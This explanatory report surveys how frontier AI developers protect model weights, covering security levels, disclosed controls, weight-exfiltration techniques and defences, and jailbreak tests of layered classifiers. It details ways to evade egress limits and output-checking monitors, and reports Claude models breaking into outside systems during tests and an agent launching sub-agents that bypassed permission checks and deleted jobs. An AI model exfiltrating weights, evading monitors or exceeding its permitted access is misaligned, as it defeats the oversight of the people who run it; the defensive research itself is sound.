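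At SL5, the network that holds the weights is completely isolated, with strict limits on any outside connection. This is hard to combine with selling access to the model, because customers need to send requests and receive answers, usually at any time of day, and attackers can target each connection that allows this. A company could much more easily isolate a model that only its own staff use, but its researchers would lose some of the convenience of working on connected machines.

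There are few public estimates of what SL4 or SL5 would cost. Ladish guessed in 2024, when AI companies were much smaller, that SL5 would take a third of a company's budget. RAND estimates that the research alone would take five years, far longer than the six to 12 months for SL3.

Lost time could matter as much as money. If tighter security slowed research by 10%, a company would lose about five weeks of progress over a year, which is more than the one-month lead that Anthropic's Model 2 had on a general capability index. A company would find this hard to accept if it expected its rivals not to slow down. A rule that slowed the company and its rivals equally would be easier to accept, at least until foreign competitors caught up.

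### The Financial Times report

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still at SL3 or slightly below it. The newspaper cited security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Daily Sabah. It is unclear from accounts of the report who carried out the assessments or what they tested. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment.

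Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has looked into both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta. She said this was well below what they needed against a state like China. To do better, they would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access, which Rosen acknowledged could slow down their work on new models.

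Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA, thought the companies could do "a lot more" and that the government should require them to. Rosen put more emphasis on what the government should offer the companies, including classified information about threats and its own security experts.

Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to keep working together on the problem. This doesn't really contradict Rosen, because a company can spend a great deal on security and still be unable to stop China.

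How far the companies are below SL3 matters a lot, because each of RAND's levels requires a long list of measures. A company that lacked only a few would be below SL3 but much safer than one that had just reached SL2, though a determined attacker looks for the missing measures. RAND thinks SL3 would probably stop crime syndicates, so if the companies are below SL3, it is uncertain whether they can deter criminals. Gupta takes the report to mean that they can deter criminals but not states.

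The report is fairly believable despite its anonymous sources, because Anthropic had already admitted much the same thing. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI, and it doesn't cover Google DeepMind, whose weights would be just as valuable to a thief.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic tightened its weight security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education make weapons capable of mass casualties. It therefore adopted stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for both the deployed model and its weights. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and isn't the same as RAND's SL3.

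Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten of the main security controls. An attempted theft shows how they fit together. Suppose a criminal sends an Anthropic engineer to a fake login page:

1. The engineer types in a password, but logging in also takes a hardware security key, which works only with the real site.
2. The criminal steals the engineer's login token instead. Anthropic's systems reject it because he isn't using an approved device or an approved network. Anyone with special privileges in the cloud also has to log in again every hour.
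3. He tries to take over the engineer's own laptop, which runs only software that Anthropic has approved.
4. If he succeeds, he still needs a second employee to approve access to the weights. Anthropic also separates its more sensitive systems from the rest of its network.
5. If he reaches the weights, technical rules stop him from saving them to storage outside Anthropic's control, and a limit on outgoing data slows the copying. Meanwhile, a central monitoring system looks for unusual activity.

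Most criminals would probably fail because they would have to get past several of these controls. A state would have a better chance, since it could exploit an unknown flaw in one of the approved programs or recruit an employee who can approve requests. ASL-3 isn't meant to stop states that specifically target Anthropic, or to stop the few other groups with comparable resources.

Outsiders can't judge how well the controls work. The August 2026 risk report again lists ten controls, but according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic removed its caveats about six of them from the public version and didn't identify which six. Hiding the caveats from attackers is reasonable, but it also leaves the public without the company's own account of the controls' weaknesses.

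Anthropic says it can't yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack, which is believable because it had little to gain from admitting this. Its claim that no other leading developer can either is less certain, because it can't see all of their defences and the claim makes its own weakness look more acceptable. But Rosen came to a similar view of OpenAI, and nothing public suggests that any company has reached SL5.

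ASL-3 also fits the threat less well than it did in 2025. If the main danger is that novices will misuse a model, it makes sense to focus on stopping ordinary thieves, because novices lack a spy agency's ability to break in. But by June 2026, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could help well-resourced attackers, some of whom could also be capable of stealing weights. thezvi criticises the company for still using only ASL-3 protections when it has a model as capable as Model 2.

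Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole protect weights well enough that theft wouldn't significantly increase the risk of a catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have a lot of access. Anthropic's own security isn't currently designed to guarantee that.

### Whether cloud staff count as insiders

Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the models run in these companies' data centres. Some of the companies' staff may therefore be able to access machines that hold the weights.

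The February report defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition doesn't require them to work for Anthropic. A critic in an online discussion objected that hundreds of people might have the opportunity and motive to get at the weights, and that many of them work for other companies with different interests. Most readers of Anthropic's safety policy wouldn't think of these people as insiders, so they wouldn't realise that the company had excluded such people from the threats it promised to stop.

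The critic also thought Anthropic should distinguish between kinds of permission. A technician may be allowed to maintain a server that runs Claude, but not to copy the weights to another machine or work on them without leaving a record. It would be natural to call either of those a security breach.

Anthropic has answered that it applies its ASL-3 protections in every cloud where it runs its models. There is also a practical argument for limiting its promise. Someone who controls a machine can get around many of its protections, whichever company employs them, and Anthropic can't vet or dismiss another company's staff. Promising protection it can't provide would be misleading. People excluded from the promise still face obstacles, such as needing a second person's approval.

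The critic has the better argument about how Anthropic should describe its security. A promise to stop corporate spies sounds as if it covers a spy at a cloud company, especially since Google sells models that compete with Claude. RAND's scale avoids this problem. SL3 covers insiders and requires suppliers to be about as secure as the company itself, so it covers cloud staff whether they count as insiders or as part of the supply chain. If Anthropic can't protect its weights from cloud staff, it isn't fully at SL3, which is consistent with what Rosen told the Financial Times.

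A spy agency that can't recruit someone at Anthropic could instead try a technician at one of the company's cloud providers, and each new provider gives the agency more people to approach. For misuse, this is probably a bigger worry than Amazon or Google stealing Claude. Both have a lot to lose, and would be more likely to use a stolen model to compete with Anthropic than to attack anyone.

### What other developers say

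The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels based on RAND's scale: roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it completely. These recommendations may differ from how secure Google's models actually are.

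This order makes sense if states are the most likely thieves, because a model that can do AI research is especially valuable to a country trying to catch up. A terrorist group would want a model that knows about pathogens. SL2 seems low for the biology model, since the attackers RAND places just above that level include well-resourced terrorists and disgruntled employees.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the kinds of security that the company's more dangerous models need, such as strict access controls and audits. It doesn't give them a RAND level, so it is harder to compare with Google's. The Financial Times report, despite its limits, is more informative about which attackers OpenAI can stop.

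China's Moonshot AI, by contrast, publishes the weights of models such as Kimi K3. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Moonshot may still want to protect a model before its release, but that security does not prevent misuse by anyone who can wait for the release.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the equipment that runs them. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code has to state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. It must then put suitable protections in place. The code exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can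 already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. It must describe how they use cybersecurity to stop anyone inside or outside the company from modifying or transferring unreleased weights without permission. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a company that admits it can't stop nation-states from stealing its weights can still comply.

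SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state government, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a quiet theft by a spy agency wouldn't have to report it under that rule, even though right after the discovery would be the best time to warn people who might become targets.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules that would close this gap. Any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody had been hurt, and so would malicious changes to the weights. The rules would help governments respond to thefts, but only those that companies notice.

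### How AI changes an attacker's chances

RAND collected its estimates before AI models were very good at hacking, and warned that the estimates might become out of date. Its scale sorts attackers by their resources and skill. If AI can replace some of that skill, a group in one class could start to perform like the class above it.

Weak attackers may gain the most. Return to the theft that takes three steps, and suppose AI raises an amateur's chance at each step from 20% to 50%, and a leading state's from 80% to 90%:

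amateur: 0.5³ ≈ 13%, up from 0.8%

leading state: 0.9³ ≈ 73%, up from 51%

The amateur becomes about 16 times as likely to succeed, while the state's chances increase by less than half. These figures are invented and again assume a victim with basic security. Both attackers would start with much lower chances against a company with strong defences. Still, the figures suggest that AI could make SL3 more urgent, because there are many more criminals than leading spy agencies.

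AI also makes it easier for attackers to keep trying. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), they can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. One criminal group tried its methods on about thirty AI companies in four days, but it never got the unreleased version of Claude it wanted.

The most capable American systems completed, on average, most of the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step test attack, while the open-weight Kimi K3 got about halfway. Attackers can strip K3's refusals, but they would have to get past the American companies' safeguards to use the stronger systems for attacks. Better refusals therefore also help protect weights, by making it harder to use one company's model to attack another.

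A test network isn't the same as an AI company with a security team watching it, but real targets have also proved vulnerable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic was running the models without cyber safeguards, and an outside evaluator's environment had given them internet access by mistake.

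Anthropic was slow to notice the break-ins. thezvi writes that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during these tests, and that the company discovered the break-ins only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI. The tests didn't involve anyone copying Anthropic's weights, which it may monitor much more closely. But since Anthropic missed its own models breaking into other people's systems, it could also miss a careful attempt to steal its weights.

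AI companies have some advantages over attackers. They can use their best models to look for flaws in their own systems before anyone else has access to those models, and they have the source code to work from. Fixing a flaw takes longer than finding it, especially when the flaw is in a supplier's equipment.

AI companies are also giving AI agents more access to their own systems. An agent that works for an engineer may be able to do much of what the engineer can, so an attacker who takes control of it gets some of an insider's access without recruiting anyone. In February, Anthropic said most of its staff who used its coding agent let it change code without approving each change. Staff usually had to approve unfamiliar commands, but they seemed bad at spotting dangerous ones because almost all the commands they saw were harmless.

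According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and no monitoring system covered them. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. The company thinks the deletion was an accident but has no record that would confirm it. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on its sensitive clusters.

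## Technical methods for stopping weights from leaving a cluster

Model weights are very large files, and the servers that hold them normally send out only small, predictable answers. Defenders can use the size of the weights to slow a theft and the predictability of the answers to detect it. These methods matter most once an attacker has got past the logins and approvals and reached a machine that holds the weights.

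### Limiting how much data can leave

An egress limit, which Anthropic already uses, caps how much data may leave a cluster in a given time. A thief who copies the weights over the network has to stay under the limit and avoid suspicion, so the theft takes:

days to leak = size of the model ÷ (compression ratio × undetected outflow per day)

The compression ratio is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. Take a model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits (two bytes) each, which makes a file of 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes. If 10 gigabytes a day can leave unnoticed and the thief doesn't compress the file, he needs:

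2,000 ÷ (1 × 10) = 200 days

That is longer than the four-month lag of open-weight models, so by the time the thief had all the weights, they could probably have downloaded an open-weight model that was as good. An egress limit can therefore prevent most of the harm without stopping the theft, as long as the copying takes longer than open-weight models take to catch up.

The 10 gigabytes is an assumption, and a company that sells access to its model can't reduce the figure to zero. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is 600 gigabytes of text, so 10 gigabytes is less than 2% of it. A company can lower the limit to just above what customers need and compress answers before they leave the cluster, as Ryan Greenblatt proposed in 2024.

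Models that only staff use are easier to protect by limiting outbound data, because a few thousand employees read far less text than millions of customers. The hardest part may be allowing legitimate transfers of the weights. A company that opens a new data centre has to send it the whole model, so it needs a separate, closely guarded way to move terabytes.

### How much smaller a thief can make the file

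Companies already compress their models to run them more cheaply, often to a half or a quarter of the original size. They can't compress them much further, because a heavily compressed model gives worse answers and the company needs good ones immediately. A thief can compress a model more, because he only has to unpack it once and can then spend time and money on training that repairs the damage.

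Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how much compression helps someone steal weights in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They replaced groups of weights with the closest match from a small shared list. Then they trained the compressed model briefly and tested it on the MMLU exam, on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller | MMLU score |
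|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11 | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when it was compressed to a fourteenth of its size. The repair training used a billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of the model's original training data. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same training, so the ability came from the compressed file.

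The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points when compressed to about an eleventh of its size. It got only a twentieth as much repair training, which may be why. The result still fits poorly with the claim in the paper's summary of 16 to 100 times compression with "minimal trade-offs".

The highest compression ratios are based on how close the weights stay to their original values. Brown and colleagues made the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 about 160 times smaller by this standard, but they didn't test whether the model could still answer questions. MMLU scores may also be a poor guide to performance on the long hacking or research tasks that would make a leading model worth stealing, since a small loss of accuracy at each step could ruin the result.

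A ratio of 14 is therefore a reasonable figure for a worked example, though nobody has shown publicly that it holds for a leading model. The theft now takes:

2,000 ÷ (14 × 10) ≈ 14 days

At a ratio of 28, it takes a week. The thief gets the model while it is still well ahead of anything he could download, and the defender has less time to catch him. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that someone notices. The thief's chance of finishing first is:

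without compression: 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

with compression: 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 87%

Compression helps an attacker less if the company already stores the model compactly. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits each. Compressing them to 1.15 bits each would shrink the file by a factor of four, not 14, and leaking it at 10 gigabytes a day would take about 40 days.

### Why pictures and voice are harder to guard than text

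What the company sells can matter as much as compression. Brown and colleagues consider a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and 100 million daily users. They assume that the attacker controls up to 200,000 accounts and can hide data in up to a tenth of what the model sends them. At the top of both ranges, their formula gives these times:

| What each user gets in a day | Time without compression | Time at 32 times compression |
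|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

Limiting outgoing data to the amount sent in normal use keeps a text service fairly safe, even if a thief uses extreme compression on the weights. The same kind of limit hardly slows a thief at a video service, because normal use already sends out so much data. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that produce images and sound, so that the machines holding its weights need to send out only text.

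These times are rough, and the shortest ones are probably too pessimistic. The calculation assumes that the daily chance of detection stays the same however active the attacker is, though a sudden burst of activity would be easier to spot. It also leaves out the work of compressing the model, which the attacker would have to do on the company's servers, where monitoring might detect it.

### Changing the weights to protect them

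Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of altering the weights to protect them. One is to train the model so that its weights are harder to compress. Compression exploits similarities between rows of weights, so the extra training penalises those similarities. This made a small model 3% to 10% harder to compress, which would add about a day to a 14-day theft.

Another is to keep changing the weights so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. This is possible because some parts of a model depend only on the product of two matrices. If the defender multiplies one matrix by O and makes the opposite change to the other, the two changes cancel:

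(O⁻ᵀW₁)ᵀ(OW₂) = W₁ᵀO⁻¹OW₂ = W₁ᵀW₂

One defence changes how a model's weights look without changing its answers. Buck Shlegeris proposed it in 2023, along with a way around it. Brown and colleagues confirmed on a single layer that an attacker could undo the change with few resources, although recovering a whole model at once was much harder. They conclude that the defence isn't enough by itself.

They prefer a watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that records when and where the company made that copy. Adding one takes a tenth of a second on a GPU. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the signature's bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message.

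The watermark takes few resources to add and could help a company find out which data centre leaked the model, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the model. Investigators also need the stolen file to read the watermark, and a spy agency is unlikely to hand that file over. Brown and colleagues didn't test whether the watermark survives deliberate attempts to remove it. Heavy compression might also destroy it by accident, because compression of that kind changes the weights far more than light training does.

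### Recomputing answers to expose hidden data

An attacker who controls a model's server could send pieces of the weights to his own accounts by encoding them in small wording choices in the model's answers. This technique, called steganography, leaves the answers looking normal, so a filter that looks for strange text will often miss it.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) presents a way to detect weight exfiltration that relies on how language models choose their words. At each step, the model gives every possible token a probability, and a random number determines which one is chosen. The computer generates these random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can work out which token the server should have chosen.

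The check has four steps:

1. A gateway outside the model's server logs each prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, well-protected server picks some of these at random and recomputes them with a trusted copy of the model.
3. It scores each token by how likely an honest server would have been to choose it.
4. Security staff investigate accounts or machines that produce too many unlikely tokens.

Checking costs much less than answering. The second server already has the full answer, so it can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another, which is typically three to ten times as fast. It also doesn't have to check everything. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, the chance that a random sample of 460 includes at least one of them is:

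1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 99%

Rinberg and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covers even ways of hiding data that nobody has thought of yet. They describe the problem as a game between an attacker and a warden. The attacker receives a random string of n bits, which represents the weights, and must write an answer that lets an outside accomplice recover the whole string. The warden sees the answer and the seed and decides whether to raise the alarm. The attacker wins if the warden doesn't raise the alarm and the accomplice recovers every bit.

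The warden's rule is (α, ε)-secure if it flags an honest answer with probability at most α, and if no attacker can win with probability more than ε above the 2⁻ⁿ chance of guessing the string. The definition needs both numbers because a rule that flagged everything would stop every attacker but be useless.

### Why harmless variation sets the limit

Honest servers sometimes produce different answers from the same seed, so the warden can't treat every difference as a sign of an attack, and the attacker may be able to hide data among them. These differences arise because computers round numbers as they calculate, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling, and occasionally this changes the next token.

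Rinberg and colleagues measured how consistently a model repeats its output by sending OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of the points in the answers, every run that reached that point continued with the same token. Nearly all the other points had two possible continuations. A Llama model running on a server the researchers controlled was consistent at 99.8% of points.

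The warden has to accept this harmless variation, and the attacker can use it. If k tokens are acceptable at some point in the answer, choosing between them can carry at most log₂ k bits. Suppose two tokens are acceptable at 2% of points, and only one everywhere else:

0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token

Without checks, an attacker could choose freely from around 65,000 tokens, so each token could carry 16 bits. The scoring is imperfect, so the warden has to accept more than the ideal set of tokens. Rinberg and colleagues tested four models with 500 prompts. On the largest, which has 30 billion parameters, they limited an attacker to less than 0.5% of the data it could send without checks. They describe this as slowing theft by a factor of more than 200.

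The benefit against a careful thief is probably smaller. He couldn't use all 16 bits even without this check, because the answers would be gibberish. Brown and colleagues think up to five bits a word is achievable in readable text, which is roughly four bits a token. If the check cuts that to 0.5% of 16 bits, or 0.08 bits, it slows the thief about 50 times:

14 days × 50 = 700 days

That is still nearly two years, and an open-weight model should have caught up long before then. The check could therefore undo most of the thief's gain from compression, if he has to send the weights out through the model's answers.

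False alarms are a bigger practical problem. Rinberg and colleagues inconsistently give the false-positive rate as below 1% and as 0.01%. In a 500-token answer, a 1% rate would mean about five false alarms, while 0.01% would mean about one in every 20 answers. At either rate, a single flagged token can't count as evidence of theft. Staff would have to look for patterns across accounts or machines, and the researchers leave open how best to do that. An attacker who spread the activity widely might escape detection.

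The check would also need adapting to a commercial service. Many companies speed up their models by generating draft text with a smaller model and verifying it with the larger one, and the tests didn't cover this. Fitting the check to such a system requires expertise in both security and how models compute their answers.

### What the check takes on trust

The guarantee holds only if the attacker has no other way to send data. Rinberg and colleagues assume that there is no physical theft and that there are no side channels, such as signalling through the timing of answers. They also assume that the attacker can't corrupt the checking server, alter the logs, predict which answers the server will check or manipulate the random numbers.

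Some of these assumptions are easier to meet than others. The checking server doesn't have to be fast and sends out almost no data, so a company can isolate it much more strictly than its customer-facing servers. Sending answers at a steady pace would reduce how much information an attacker can signal through timing.

The check also doesn't cover weights that leave from a developer's computer or a backup system. If backups are encrypted, an attacker can copy the encrypted file from a less secure place and then needs only a short key from the main cluster. The size of the weights then no longer protects them, so the company has to guard the keys at least as well as the weights.

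An attacker who controlled 10,000 servers could send a ten-thousandth of the model from each and finish before anyone reviewed the alarms. An egress limit on the whole cluster prevents this, and the check makes a slow theft under the limit take much longer, so the two methods work better together than either does alone.

### Scrambling the model in memory

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) assumes that an AI company's software is safe but that someone can read data from the hardware it runs on. This could happen when the company rents servers in another firm's data centre. Another customer's machine might gain access to the GPU's memory, or someone in the building might attach a device to the connection between the processor and the GPU.

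Such an attacker gets raw bytes without a record of which part of the model they belong to. Normally he can do without one, because the usual software stores weights in long unbroken blocks, in a predictable order, and leaves them there while the service runs. Earlier researchers had reconstructed a neural network exactly just by listening to that connection.

The CloakLM software breaks up this order. It loads the layers in a random sequence, scatters their contents across the GPU's memory and can rearrange them while the model runs. It also fills the connection's spare capacity with meaningless traffic, which increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes of memory from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

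Jain and colleagues tried to rebuild models from copied memory. They could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours without CloakLM, but failed even at 64 megabytes with it. They lacked the hardware to attack the connection, so they only simulated that attack, and they used a small model that sorts inputs into two groups. CloakLM reduced the copied model's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

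The protection adds little delay. Loading a model took 9 to 36 seconds longer, and Jain and colleagues found no measurable slowdown in its answers as long as CloakLM rearranged the memory only about once every thousand steps.

But eight hours is a weak test of a defence against a state, which could keep the copied memory and work on it for months. Jain and colleagues aim only to make rebuilding the model take more effort than training a new one, and their experiments don't establish that it would. CloakLM also offers no protection against an attacker who takes over the operating system, because they can then read the map of where everything is. Rinberg's method is designed for that kind of attacker.

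### Confidential computing

Confidential computing, which RAND includes in SL4, runs the model in a sealed-off part of the hardware that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to read. Data stays encrypted as it travels between the processor and the GPU, and the hardware blocks unauthorised software from reading the GPU's memory. Before sending the weights, a company can request signed proof that the hardware is genuine and running the right software.

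This could be especially useful to Anthropic, because the cloud staff who manage its machines could no longer read the weights just by controlling the software.

Jain and colleagues cite estimates that confidential computing makes answers about 10% to 20% slower, and say most services don't use it. It also usually doesn't protect the connections between racks of servers, and when a model runs on many machines, a single machine without it can break the protection for the whole model.

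Another gap is that the weights remain unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. The GPU has to read them constantly. If a 2-terabyte model uses all its weights for every token and produces 50 tokens a second, its GPUs together read:

2 terabytes × 50 = 100 terabytes per second

Model weights contain so much data that decrypting them continuously would slow the model down too much. Someone who can physically probe the chip or get around its access controls might therefore still be able to read them.

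Academics have already broken some of the protections on the processor's side. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems, and could then make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, including in the checks for Nvidia's GPUs. The attack requires physical access to the server, which Intel and AMD don't promise to protect against. It is a serious problem for a company that wants protection from the people who run the data center, but much less so for one worried about remote hackers.

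### Hardware built to hold weights

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. The experts ranked confidential computing fourth among AI security priorities by importance, but not in the top ten for cost-effectiveness. They ranked a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device designed specifically to protect model weights, eighth by importance. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies. Irregular could benefit from several of the other recommendations but has less to gain from this one.

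Banks use tamper-resistant devices to protect encryption keys. The key never leaves the device, which does the encrypting and can erase the key if someone tries to open the case. A similar device for model weights would be much harder to build because a key is tiny and a model takes up terabytes. If the device sent the weights to an ordinary GPU, they would be readable in the GPU's memory. The device would therefore have to contain the chips that run the model, or at least extend its protection to them.

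A module like that could protect the weights even from someone who stole the whole server, but it would take years to develop and need the chipmakers' cooperation.

### The thieves who remain

Each method assumes a particular kind of thief:

| Method | Whom it slows or stops | Who can still get the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limit | An intruder copying the model over the network | Anyone who can carry out a drive or use an approved transfer |
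| Recomputing answers | An intruder hiding data in the model's answers | Someone using a side channel, a developer's computer or a backup |
| CloakLM | Someone reading raw memory or traffic from outside the server's software | An intruder who controls that software |
| Confidential computing | Cloud staff and hackers who control the machine's other software | Someone who can tamper with the hardware |
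| Secure weight module | Someone who seizes or opens the server | A supplier who builds in a flaw |

A bribed employee is a problem for nearly all of these methods, because he may have permission to do what an intruder has to do in secret. An engineer who is allowed to send models to new data centres could choose the wrong destination. If a second person must approve each transfer, a spy agency has to recruit two people. Gekker and colleagues also recommend repeatedly checking whether staff have money troubles that could make them open to bribery, since someone's finances can change after they are hired.

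The size of the weights file offers almost no protection against physical seizure, since two terabytes fit on one small drive. Encrypting stored weights helps if the thief takes a drive without the key. A running server is more vulnerable because its GPUs hold the weights in readable form. So until secure weight modules exist, the company depends on guards, locks and cameras.

Compromised hardware is the hardest problem, because every defence relies on some piece of equipment working as its maker claims. A hidden flaw in the device that enforces the egress limit could let the whole model through. Buying that device and the servers from different suppliers would make it harder for one planted flaw to defeat both. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a similar precaution for their own method, with several checking servers isolated from each other and run by different teams, so that an attacker would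 have to corrupt all of them.

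## How well refusals and classifiers hold

Companies pay people to jailbreak their models, and independent testers try too, but nobody runs public contests to steal a leading model's weights. The companies and testers report their results in hours of expert work or in dollars, so jailbreaks can be roughly compared with theft. The results vary widely. In July 2026, testers could jailbreak one leading model for $58 but couldn't jailbreak two others.

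### The layers around a model

Anthropic introduced layered safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model is trained to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. If a user words a request cleverly enough to get past that training, classifiers that check the conversation while the model answers can cut the answer off.

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the harmful questions in a field, because it expects an attacker to need many answers. The classifiers aren't meant to hide isolated facts, such as the formula of a well-known poison. Anthropic worries less about jailbreaks that make the model much less capable, because poor answers are unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

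Other systems search stored conversations. They don't have to work as fast as the model replies, so they can use more computing and make fewer mistakes, but the user already has the answer by the time they run. They can still reveal a new jailbreak or give the company grounds to ban an account. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks and works with firms that look for them on forums and black markets.

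When the company learns of a jailbreak, it has a language model write many variations on it and trains a classifier to block them. It aims to do this within days to weeks, depending on how serious the threat is. The training also helps, though less, against other kinds of attacks.

### Three thousand hours of attacks

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because they start from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to allow and what to block. The constitution allows explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone purify a restricted chemical. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that a helpful-only model writes example conversations of both kinds, which the researchers translate, reword and disguise before training the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another checks the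 answer as it is generated and estimates after every token whether the whole answer will be harmful.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent more than 3,000 hours, probably closer to 4,700. Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When the researchers required about the same detail as an unprotected model, the best attacker got six answers.

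The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers built a more lenient version. In automated tests, a model with these classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of requests in real traffic and cost 23.7% more to run.

A 95% refusal rate still leaves room for persistence. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, someone who made 20 attempts would have a good chance of getting at least one answer:

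1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The goal of the contests was to find universal jailbreaks, because a method that works every time is much more useful than a single answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that someone eventually found a universal jailbreak in a bug bounty.

### Cheaper classifiers

Later attackers found ways to make the question and the answer each look harmless when a classifier read them separately. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of very hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. The difference between the two suggests that a skilled attacker could find a method that reduces the model's ability even less.

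In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one classifier read the question and answer together. This made jailbreaks harder but cost 50% more than the older design. To save money, they then used a small classifier to screen everything and a larger one to check only what looked suspicious.

In the final version, a linear probe does the screening. It uses numbers that the protected model has already computed while writing its answer:

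estimated chance of harm = σ(w · a + b)

A probe uses values learned in training to turn the model's internal activity at one token into a score between 0 and 1. For a mid-sized open-weight model, this takes about 377,000 calculations per token, while running even a small separate model takes about 8 billion. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system averages the two scores.

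Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each design with eight dangerous questions, and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five answers with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer read separately | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
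| Read together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

People spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final version. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

The saving in cost is large and clear, but the gain in robustness over the middle two designs is not. If the final version were only as robust as the one that first read questions and answers together, 198,000 attempts should have turned up 1.75 vulnerabilities on average. The chance of finding one or none would be:

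e^(−1.75) × (1 + 1.75) ≈ 48%

The same calculation for the oldest design gives about 12%, so the final version is probably better. The comparison is rough because the designs protected different models and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between tests.

The contests also leave out some of the best attackers. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but outside experts did. They needed substantial effort and automated tools, but a well-funded attacker could pay for both.

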